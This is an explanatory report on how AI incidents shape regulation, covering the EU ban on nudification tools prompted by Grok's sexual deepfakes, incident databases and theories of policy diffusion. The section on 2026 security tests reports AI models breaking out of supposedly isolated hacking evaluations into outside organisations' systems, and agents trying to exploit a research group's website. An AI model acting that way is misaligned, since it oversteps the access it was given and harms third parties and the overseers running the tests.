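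*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban on AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to that use. A companion clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

A company that offers a dedicated nudification tool breaks the rule because making such images is the tool's intended purpose. A company that offers a general system such as Grok breaks it only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people report. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if it does so to make such material. The AI Act does not treat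 private individuals acting for themselves as deployers, so they are subject to national criminal law instead.

The test for general systems is good evidence that Grok shaped the text, because legislators concerned only with dedicated nudification sites would not have needed it.

As worded, though, the ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. Many of the requests in January were for pictures of strangers in bikinis or underwear. The ban concerns "intimate parts" and explicit acts, and it exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. Whether a see-through bikini counts will depend on how authorities and courts read those phrases. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. X's promise of 14 January was broader than the law on this point, because it mentioned bikinis.

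The maximum fine for a violation is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million a year would face a maximum fine of €70,000, while the limit for a company the size of SpaceX is around €1 billion or more.

### Who enforces the ban

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities enforce the ban with the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court. Each member state has to name its authority. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

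In Belgium, for example, digital minister Vanessa Matz had backed the amendment, told the Commission how the country planned to organise enforcement and set money aside. The telecommunications regulator will probably take the main role, but parliament still has to vote on the law that would give it the job, and The Brussels Times reported that no date had been set. Matz blamed the delay on Belgium's decision to involve several specialised authorities, each of which needs a formal appointment.

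Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, according to an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the Parliament. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. A first-day check cannot predict how many sites will survive a year of enforcement, but the operators had known the date for months and most were evidently not deterred.

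The Commission used the DSA to target the services through which people find these tools. On the day the ban took effect, it sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The three American senators had urged the same approach on Apple and Google in January, which avoids having to find an operator with no office in Europe.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban, since X had been free to ignore rules that already applied to it. The objection is strong for Grok, which is built into a platform the Commission supervises directly, but weaker for small nudification sites, which the heaviest DSA duties do not cover. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, argued that removing images after the harm is "not nearly enough". Of these rules, only the ban on the tools applies before anyone has made an image.

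*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), the same think tank's study of members of the European Parliament, makes a similar case, but its figures need careful reading. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and found 50 of them, including 46 women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The headline figure of one in six female members counts all 46 women. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another category covers 22 members whose portrait or biography appeared on a page beside a link to a nudification tool. Those pages contain no deepfake yet, but visitors are encouraged to make one, and deleting images would not address this.

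### Which laws Grok caused

Governments announced or enforced a lot of other legislation on sexual deepfakes in 2026. Ministers often presented it as a response to the Grok deepfakes, though much of it predated them.

| Measure | Before Grok's images | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| British offence of making a sexual deepfake or asking for one | Announced in April 2024; in a statute of 2025 | In force from 6 February 2026 |
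| British ban on nudification tools | Announced in December 2025, before the images spread | Ministers promoted it as part of their response |
| British deadline of 48 hours for removing intimate images | None | Proposed in February; law by October |
| American Take It Down Act | Signed in May 2025 | Removal duty applied from May 2026, as scheduled |
| American DEFIANCE Act, letting victims sue | Introduced in January 2024 | Passed by the Senate on 13 January 2026 |
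| Canada's Bill C-16, making it a crime to share sexual deepfakes | Introduced in December 2025 | Solomon cited it in his response to the scandal |
| Indian deadline for removing intimate images | 24 hours | Two hours from February 2026 |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Absent from the bill of November 2025 | Agreed in May; applies from 2 December 2026 |

The EU ban and the British removal deadline are the clearest cases of new rules that followed the scandal. The scandal probably also sped up two measures that had already been written. Britain had passed its offence of creating sexual deepfakes the year before but brought it into force only within weeks of the first reports. Versions of the DEFIANCE Act had been before the Senate for two years when senators passed it without a recorded vote, three days after Indonesia blocked Grok.

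The Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect on a date Congress had set a year earlier, so it was not part of the regulatory response to Grok.

Britain may have copied its deadline for removing intimate images from the United States. Its limit is 48 hours, the same as Congress chose in 2025, while India chose two hours and the EU has set no fixed limit, as Shultz and colleagues observe. Two days is a round number, so the match is weaker evidence of copying than the three-hour reminders in American chatbot laws. But the American rule already existed when British ministers proposed theirs.

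Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has also added duties under existing law. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that their deadline for curbing the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes, was only weeks away. The companies that must comply include X, whose conduct in January Ofcom was still investigating.

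## Serious incidents that changed little in other countries

People study Clearview, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok because all four drew official action in several countries. Choosing cases by their outcome creates selection bias, meaning that the sample differs systematically from the whole it is supposed to represent, so general lessons from these four call for caution.

Studying only incidents that led to regulation makes incidents seem more likely to produce it than they are. Someone who studies six scandals that each led to new rules will conclude that scandals lead to new rules, even if hundreds of others did not. It can also point to the wrong cause. Sympathetic victims may seem to explain why a response spread, but that explanation fails if incidents with equally sympathetic victims led to no such response.

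### How many incidents there are

Human editors at the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, review reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the database's count at 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to collect cases from news in many languages. The monitor recorded 435 cases in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, roughly eleven times the database's rate.

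Both totals have kept rising. The database's numbering had reached 1361 by the end of January 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and at least 1828 by mid-November. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December.

These figures don't measure how often AI causes harm. Editors add old events as they find them, so the 467 or more new numbers since January do not mean that 2026 has already been worse than 2025. Atherton explains in his August roundup that election videos in Kosovo prompted him to search local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Harm that no journalist noticed, or that only local papers covered, is usually left out.

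The OECD's software has a different weakness, because it counts warnings as hazards. Its entries for 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes. Growing press interest in AI also raises the total. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Finding out what followed a typical incident is harder still. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract reported responses from one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident collections. The model found no response for about 29% of the entries. A response could be an apology, advice to users or a denial, and an incident recorded in several collections could count more than once.

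*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that knowing who was responsible did not make a formal response more likely. Incidents with no known developer or operator, four-fifths of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents that editors had tagged with a response. Those responses came from victims, parents and legislators. The paper suggests that having nobody to hold accountable helped mobilise them. This fits the rapid spread of American laws on sexual deepfakes.

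There have been six regulatory waves and more than 1,800 numbered entries, or about one wave for every 300 entries. That ratio is misleadingly low because many entries are scams, fake campaign videos or invented citations in court filings, which no foreign parliament would be expected to notice. A fairer test would count only incidents that seemed serious enough to lead to regulation in other countries.

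| Incident | Official action at home | Official action abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Elaine Herzberg, March 2018 | Arizona suspended Uber's road tests; prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber | Ontario, where Uber had stopped its own tests, widened its testing rules in January 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal, 2018 to 2021 | The cabinet resigned; the state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000; the privacy regulator fined the tax authority twice; the government opened a public register of its algorithms | EU rules on AI in benefit decisions, probably in small part |
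| Break-ins during security tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | White House mandate on AI reporting in October | Too early to judge in December 2026 |

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

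Her death fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than most AI incidents. It was sudden, it had one named victim, and the police released video from the car within days. Even so, testing hardly slowed. Arizona's order applied only to Uber, and Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a paid robotaxi service near Phoenix that December. California began allowing tests with nobody at the wheel two weeks after the crash, under rules it had already approved. A bill to loosen federal rules did not pass the Senate that year, but senators had been holding it up before the crash.

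Foreign governments had little to act on, because Uber stopped its tests everywhere, including Toronto, before any of them had to decide whether to halt them. The investigators blamed the driver, Uber's poor supervision and Arizona's weak oversight, which officials elsewhere could regard as somebody else's failings. Competition probably mattered too, since governments wanted the industry and any that tightened its rules alone risked losing test programmes to a neighbour.

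Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024, but it came from a review that ministers had announced twelve days before Herzberg died.

Richards and colleagues point out that investigators published an unusual amount of detail about the crash, and that one later study used it to identify 24 sources of risk. A shortage of information therefore does not explain the lack of response. Engineers and regulators anywhere could learn from the case without their government passing a law.

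### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why they had scored high. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* showed that the model used lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Parents who had made small mistakes could have to repay everything they had received, and many fell deep into debt.

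The model was only part of the cause. It selected people for checks, but under the law as officials and judges applied it, a missing signature could lead to a ruinous debt. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, legislators, civil servants and the courts. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the problem was mostly Dutch law.

Europe's AI Act is a partial counter-example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned. Its high-risk category includes systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which covers the Dutch case. Dutch members of the European Parliament cited the scandal during the negotiations, and the final act requires public bodies to assess how such systems affect people's fundamental rights before using them. However, the Commission had already set out its plan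 for a risk-based law in February 2020, so the act would have existed without the scandal, though the scandal may have strengthened particular clauses. The EU has also postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

Other countries' benefit agencies kept scoring people. In 2024 Amnesty criticised similar systems in Denmark, and French campaign groups went to the country's highest administrative court over the risk scores that its family benefits fund gives claimants. Australia abandoned Robodebt, an automated scheme that had demanded unlawful repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, but it did so in 2019 after a challenge in its own courts.

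The case drew little response abroad partly because it came to light over years, mostly in Dutch, and no company was selling the same product in other countries. With Clearview and Grok, regulators could act against a foreign company, whereas a government that learned from the Dutch case would have had to restrict itself.

### Break-ins during security tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Two of the three had not noticed. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed others in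 September. The tests measured hacking skills and should have been sealed off from the internet.

Irregular, a security firm that had worked on tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, attributed the incidents to the same fault in the test set-up. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm would not say whether other clients had been affected.

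The American government was slow to respond. On 26 September Marcus (2026) complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that it had opened no investigation and made no statement. The figure in the title comes from an Axios report and covers many kinds of security incidents, most of which are not known to have caused harm. Federal regulators were taking up the matter by 1 October, according to *Сбежали, нагадили и спалились* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. On 9 October Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, linked the new mandate to incidents Anthropic had reported involving government systems.

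Within the United States, the incidents changed policy in under three months. The involvement of government systems may have mattered more than the number of break-ins. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do.

The mandate was only eight weeks old in early December, too soon to count the incidents among those that changed little abroad. Foreign rules may still come slowly, for three reasons. All four companies are American, so a rule made in Washington applies to them directly. A foreign ministry cannot block a private test the way Indonesia blocked a chatbot. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations when it disclosed its first three cases, so governments could not easily tell whether their own companies were among them.

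There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Marcus mentions a German website among those affected, so the harm can cross borders. The problem also recurred in late October, when AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, during another firm's safety test, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

### Which events move policy

Even in the country where it happens, harm to individuals may have little influence on a government's plans for AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the American federal government published from 2016 to 2020, a period that includes Herzberg's death. He coded the problems, solutions, events and statistics in each document. The documents often discussed ethics, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic gains and competition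 with other countries.

Schiff offers possible explanations, which he calls incomplete. Privacy seems to have technical fixes, while reducing inequality would require changes that many American officials do not accept. Agencies also tend to interpret broad ethical goals through their existing habits. Strategy papers may understate the effect of incidents because they are meant to promote an industry, and the study ends two years before ChatGPT's release. The study is still good evidence that an event can dominate the news without becoming part of official reasoning.

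The Option Space, an online newsletter, compared events that might have led countries to sign agreements. It chose well-documented cases that people often cite in debates about AI and that ended with different amounts of cooperation, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concluded that agreements are more likely when five conditions hold:

- An existing institution can bring governments together and draft rules.
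- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests line up.
- A workable solution is ready.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released almost no radiation. Foreign governments sent observers and changed their own operator training and emergency planning, but signed no treaty. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe in 1986, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, had two binding conventions ready within five months. An agreement to protect the ozone layer took longer. Scientists raised the alarm in 1974, and industry resisted for a decade. By the time researchers found the ozone hole in 1985, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

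With so few cases and five conditions, the comparison cannot show which condition matters most. The cases were also chosen partly for their fame, which brings back a milder form of selection bias. The essay's own example of Fukushima suggests that institutions alone may not be enough. That accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was available, but it led only to a non-binding plan. Agreements are also a demanding measure of success, since Three Mile Island would count as a failure even though it changed practice in many countries.

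Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist who introduced a panel at the 2026 Dublin conference, said it is "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", according to Bracy. He said the things that matter are timing, public pressure, media reaction and how shocks combine. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are an example of shocks combining. American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants. The idea stayed mostly American for seven years, until Chernobyl gave operators in other countries a reason to copy it.

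## What made some responses spread faster and further

A government or regulator nearly always responds quickly to an AI incident. In all eight cases in the table, one acted within about five weeks of the trigger, and in seven of them within three weeks. The number of others that followed varied far more. No country outside South Korea acted on its Telegram scandal, while at least 17 countries acted on DeepSeek.

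The table counts the European Commission as a country, and counts American states separately where they wrote most of the rules. It leaves out criminal inquiries into individuals. Nobody keeps a full register of official responses, so the counts are minimums. They also include some cases where officials had begun work before the incident, so they overstate what the incidents caused.

| Trigger | Days to first action | Acted within 30 days | Acted within a year | Most common action | Strongest sign of copying |
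|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car kills Elaine Herzberg, March 2018 | 8 | 1 | 1 | Suspension | None |
| Newspaper exposes Clearview AI, January 2020 | 34 | 0 | About 6 | Investigation | Citations and shared evidence |
| ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Investigation | Joint work in a task force |
| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | 18 | 1 | 16 states (election deepfake laws) and the federal government | Statute | Shared text |
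| Telegram deepfakes in South Korea, August 2024 | About 7 | 1 | 1 | Statute | None |
| Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, October 2024 | 17 | 1 | 2 states, the federal government, Britain and Australia | Statute | Shared text |
| Release of DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 | At least 16 | At least 17 | Investigation and device ban, about equally | Shared text, inside Australia |
| Grok's sexual deepfakes, December 2025 | About 9 | 11 | 12 by December 2026 | Investigation | None documented |

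Emergency measures spread quickly. Eleven of the twelve jurisdictions that acted on Grok did so in the first month, as did nearly all of those that acted on DeepSeek. Statutes took longer, but more states kept adopting them. Two states had companion chatbot laws a year after the Setzer lawsuit, and about a dozen had them eight months after that.

### Victims, simplicity and cost

Sympathetic victims explain less of this difference than one might expect. DeepSeek drew the widest response before anyone had identified a user it had harmed. Elaine Herzberg and the South Korean schoolgirls were as sympathetic as any victims in the table, but almost no other government acted on their cases. Victims seem to matter more for passing statutes, because bereaved parents can testify and few legislators want to vote against a bill named after a child who died.

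The political scientist Sean Nicholson-Crotty proposed in 2009 that laws spread fastest among the American states when the public cares strongly about the subject and the law is technically simple. In those cases, legislators who expect quick credit from voters skip checking how the policy turned out elsewhere. A complicated law loses much of this speed because someone has to work out how to write it.

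Later tests support the idea with some reservations. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) used a new measure of adoption speed and also found that complexity weakened the effect of public attention. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022) found the same result in a much larger database, but the size of the effect varied widely between the collections of laws that make up the database, so the pattern describes the average law better than any particular one. Volden and Makse's *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* covered 27 criminal justice policies from 1973 to 2002 and found that both complexity and compatibility with past practice affected adoption.

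The AI cases fit this research fairly well. Device bans and amendments to existing sexual offences are simple to write. Of the duties in the companion chatbot laws, the reminder every three hours spread most widely and is among the easiest to write. Age checks, which are hard to design, came only in later laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that no scandal had prompted, then delayed it and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026.

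Disruption explains much of the difference in how far the responses to DeepSeek and ChatGPT spread. A device ban inconveniences only civil servants, while a suspension cuts off the whole public. Clearview counts against this explanation, because an inquiry into a company with no public users takes no service away from the public, yet only about six countries opened one in the first year.

### Legal powers, foreign firms, elections and the press

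An existing legal power is close to necessary for a fast suspension, but it is not sufficient. Every data protection authority in the EU could have suspended ChatGPT, but only Italy's did. Britain lacked such a power when it responded to Grok. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom must go through a court to block a service and needs nearly as much evidence for a temporary order as for a full one. Even an improved process, Griffiths added, would remain "court-led" and therefore not especially quick. The letter suggested a new power to order interim action directly in urgent cases.

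Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, also attributed the differences between governments to national legal frameworks and domestic politics. They wrote on 16 January, when most authorities were still choosing a response. India and Brazil had both blocked large platforms before, but neither blocked Grok, which shows that politics can outweigh the law.

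Whether a firm was foreign explains only some of the responses. Foreign firms should be easier to act against, because they employ few local voters and lobby from a distance, and this fits DeepSeek, Clearview and the three Asian blocks of Grok. But American states wrote the companion chatbot laws against American companies, and Uber was a foreign firm to every government that did nothing after Herzberg's death. Suspicion of a particular home government explains the device bans better, since OpenAI was as foreign to Australia and Taiwan as DeepSeek was, but neither government singled out OpenAI's chatbot for a ban.

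Elections clearly mattered in one case, the rush of American election deepfake laws in the spring of 2024. The jump in sexual deepfake laws came in 2025, when few states were voting, and the countries that acted on DeepSeek and Grok had unrelated electoral calendars. Elections could also matter less visibly, if politicians watch how voters elsewhere react to a measure. *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (McCann, 2014) describes a study by Gilardi of cuts to unemployment benefits, in which right-wing governments responded more to news of how the cuts had affected votes, and left-wing governments to news of how the cuts had affected unemployment. Nobody has tested whether ministers who regulate AI behave the same way.

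Heavy press coverage accompanied both of the largest international waves. It also followed Herzberg's death, which led to little regulation, and the fake images of Taylor Swift, which led to no federal law that year. It is hard to test whether coverage helped responses spread, because official responses are themselves news. Indonesia's block made headlines, so the wave itself caused some of the attention to Grok in mid-January.

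### Networks and the states that act first

Governments copied one another most visibly when they already belonged to the same network. Australian states reused the federal finding on DeepSeek, and American legislators reused one another's bills through groups such as Public Citizen. Such networks can also limit copying. Europe's data protection authorities have the closest ties of any regulators in the table, and in April 2023 they used those ties to set up a task force instead of issuing more suspensions.

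In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced 602 state policies up to 2020 and found that the way policies spread between states has changed since the 1950s. Until 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a law if nearby states already had it. Since then, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control. This effect hardly changed when they controlled for survey measures of public opinion, which suggests that it does not merely reflect differences in what voters wanted. Adoption has also become faster, mostly for laws that no more than 20 states end up passing. The study does not prove what caused these patterns. *Policy innovation adoption across the diffusion life course* reports a compatible result, that neighbours are influential early in a policy's spread and ideological allies throughout.

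By January 2026, 46 states had a sexual deepfake law, so these laws do not fit the partisan pattern. State AI bills as a whole fit it better. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Washington think tank Brookings, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. They compared states by the age of their population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how residents vote.

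The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits that go with an outcome. Two combinations went with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, as in Nevada and Virginia, and high income with a Democratic governor, as in Massachusetts and Connecticut. New York, California and four other states had both combinations. Republican-leaning electorates went with few bills, as did populations that were both older and poorer.

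The method reports coverage, the share of an outcome that a combination of factors accounts for. The pairing of Democratic voters with younger residents had coverage of 50% to 75%. Coverage is not an effect size of the kind Shipan and Volden calculated for cities, so this range does not show that the pairing raised a state's output by any particular amount. The study also did not test whether wealth or party has more influence.

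The count of 385 bills also cannot include everything that legislators introduced in nearly three years, because BSA, the software industry group, had found 407 AI bills by early February 2024 alone. The passage on method refers to bills tracked for the 2025 session, which may account for the shortfall. If so, the findings describe roughly one year.

Denford and colleagues did not include incidents among their conditions, so their study can suggest where bills appear but not when. The traits they studied explained transparency bills, including those on deepfakes and chatbots, less well than other kinds. Only two narrow combinations of traits were associated with many transparency bills, and each accounted for a small share of the states that had many. Denford and colleagues suggest that individual advocates matter more on these subjects. The companion chatbot laws of 2026 support this suggestion,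 because the states that passed one include Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Georgia, which all vote Republican.

Findings on wealth differ. DellaVigna and Kim found that richer and larger states were no more likely to originate policies, while high income appears in several of the Brookings combinations. DellaVigna and Kim looked at which states adopted a law first, whereas Brookings counted the bills introduced. A rich state with a large legislative staff may introduce many AI bills without being the first to pass any.

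With seven possible drivers and eight cases, almost any combination of drivers could be made to fit. The safest reading is that those who acted in the first month had easy measures available and the powers to take them, and that the statutes that spread afterwards had advocates with a simple text to offer.

### Copying or a common shock

Boushey found a way to put numbers on the difference between a shared shock and contagion. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, borrowed a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass devised in 1969 to forecast sales of new products. In plain notation, for each year:

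new adopters = (*a* + *b* × share of states that already have the policy) × number of states that do not

The first coefficient, *a*, measures the influence of anything that reaches every state at once. The second, *b*, measures influence between states. A high *a* produces an immediate rush of adoptions, and a high *b* produces the S-shaped curve.

Boushey estimated both for 81 policies that at least ten states had adopted. The averages were 0.02 for *a* and 1.03 for *b*, but policies varied widely. Laws requiring motorcycle helmets had an *a* of 0.31, because Congress had tied highway money to them. At that value, about 27% of states would adopt in the first year even if no other state had. The Amber Alert, a system for broadcasting news of abducted children, had an *a* of zero and a *b* of 3.01. Once a tenth of the states had it, the remaining states were adopting it at a rate of about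 30% a year, and the rate rose with each new adopter. Boushey calls this kind of rapid, contagious spread a policy outbreak. Restaurant smoking bans, with a *b* of 0.19, spread slowly.

The eight child welfare policies had an average *b* of 1.28, compared with 0.27 for the five on professional licensing. This is consistent with the idea that voters reward quick action to protect children, but the samples are small, and the difference across the groups Boushey compared was not statistically significant.

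The model cannot show whether AI regulation spreads because of incidents or because governments copy each other. Boushey's theory allows a focusing event to raise *a*, the measure of outside pressure, but the three policies he used to test outside pressure all spread quickly because of federal mandates or grants. He also left out every policy that fewer than ten states adopted, so his sample has the same selection bias as a study of famous scandals. A high *b* does not prove copying either. McCann cites a formal model in which separate reactions to similar focusing events produce the same curve.

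The responses to Grok, DeepSeek and ChatGPT came mostly in the first weeks, which suggests a common shock. Imitation could produce the same pattern, since Shipan and Volden found that its effect fades fast. But it is a poor explanation for the first few days, when authorities in Paris, New Delhi and London all took up Grok within four days of one another. A common shock explains the investigations of Grok and ChatGPT, the international restrictions on DeepSeek and the matching rulings on Clearview as well as copying does.

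It cannot explain borrowed wording, such as the three-hour reminders in American chatbot laws or the leftover phrases in Delaware's deepfake law. Learning is the best-supported of the four mechanisms, but officials mostly learned how to write a rule and whether it would survive in court. There is hardly any evidence that they studied how it affected the harm.

Emulation is harder to find. Possible cases include the Philippine block of Grok and Britain's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images. McCann points out that a state that studies another's policy and then copies it could be either learning or mimicking. Competition mainly slowed regulation, most plausibly in the case of self-driving cars. There is no good evidence that a stronger government made any government in the table restrict an AI product.

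### What ends a wave

A company can stop a wave of suspensions by changing its product, but regulators will still investigate. No country blocked Grok after 15 January, the day after X promised to stop it undressing real people, yet Canada, Brazil and the European Commission all opened or widened cases in the following two weeks. Ofcom's response on 15 January was typical. It called the change "a welcome development" but said that its investigation would continue, to find out what had gone wrong. Even a partial fix can stop suspensions, and Reuters' tests of Grok later that month showed that X's fix was only partial.

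Statutes are even harder for a company to head off, because they cover a whole class of products, including those of companies that have promised nothing. A suspension applies to one service and loses its purpose when that service changes. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, and about ten more states still passed companion chatbot laws over the following nine months.

A central body can end a wave of national measures by taking over the issue. Europe's ChatGPT task force did this in 2023, and the GDPR's one-stop shop has a similar effect for any company with a European base. Central action reduces the number of national measures more than it reduces official concern, so counting the countries that acted understates how concerned European officials were.

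Court rulings usually come too late to affect how a response spreads. The Rome judgment on ChatGPT came three years after the suspension. But the Californian rulings on election deepfakes came while other states were still drafting their laws, and most of those states switched from bans to labels. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, a federal court has also blocked parts of Montana's election deepfake law. No new states adopted election deepfake laws in the second half of 2025. The court defeats may have contributed, but most state legislatures finish their sessions by the summer, and sexual deepfake laws also spread to only one more state in those months.

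### Pressure from Washington

A powerful government can also push back on behalf of its companies. In January 2026, while British ministers were weighing their response to Grok, the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna said she was drafting legislation to impose sanctions on Britain and its prime minister, Keir Starmer, if the country banned X. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said in a television interview that nothing was off the table.

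Britain did not ban X. The threat may have made ministers more cautious, but the legal obstacles that Griffiths described would have prevented a quick ban anyway. Ofcom's investigation went ahead and by 14 October had reached the stage at which the regulator decides whether X broke the law, The News International reported. X had meanwhile made promises on a separate subject, hate and terrorist content, including to review flagged posts within 24 hours on average and assess 85% of them within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X met its speed targets in the first quarterly report, though Ofcom still had concerns about how it handled such content.

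Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that the European Commission began to consider pausing parts of the AI Act after complaints from Washington and from European businesses and politicians. The EU has since postponed the act's duties on high-risk systems, and it added the ban on nudification tools in the same package of amendments. The pressure delayed rules that officials had planned for years, but it did not stop the ban, which followed a scandal.

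US President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to set conditions that could cost those states some federal broadband money. Trump's advisers were to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state rules, except those on child safety. The order threatened California most, because it had enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

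The order did not cancel any state law, as Techdirt pointed out in *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), responding to headlines that suggested otherwise. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can override a state statute. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules when Addicting Info reviewed the dispute on 26 October 2026.

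In the main court case, Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's law on high-risk AI. The Justice Department joined the suit, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. Colorado replaced the law with the narrower version the next month, and litigation over what remains continues. The order may have contributed to that change, but industry had been attacking the law since 2024 and the state had already postponed it.

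The order has not visibly slowed laws that followed an incident. Most of the companion chatbot laws came after Trump signed it, and its exemption for child safety helps explain why. Its funding threat is also weaker than the one Congress used for motorcycle helmets. Congress tied a large, established stream of highway money to a single simple law, whereas the order threatens part of one broadband programme and leaves officials to decide which laws count as burdensome.

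### The Brussels Effect

Rules can also spread between countries without any incident. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes one such process, the Brussels Effect, in which EU standards become the norm elsewhere because the EU market is too large for companies to give up. Companies may apply the European rule to all their customers because that is cheaper than running two versions, and other governments may use the European law as a template.

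The GDPR is the usual example of a law that spread to other countries. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. It also affected later responses to AI incidents. The data protection authority that enforces Brazil's law was one of the three bodies that told xAI in January 2026 to stop Grok's images.

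*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecast that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act, above all in large American companies selling high-risk systems such as medical devices. It estimated that high-risk systems made up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. Three years later Crum was more doubtful, because privacy law built on long-established rights, whereas regulators are still unsure what the main risks of AI are, and many of the act's requirements are procedural. Crum expects governments to watch one another's experiments and borrow selectively, with the EU as one source among several. The high-risk duties have been postponed, so there has been little chance to test either forecast.

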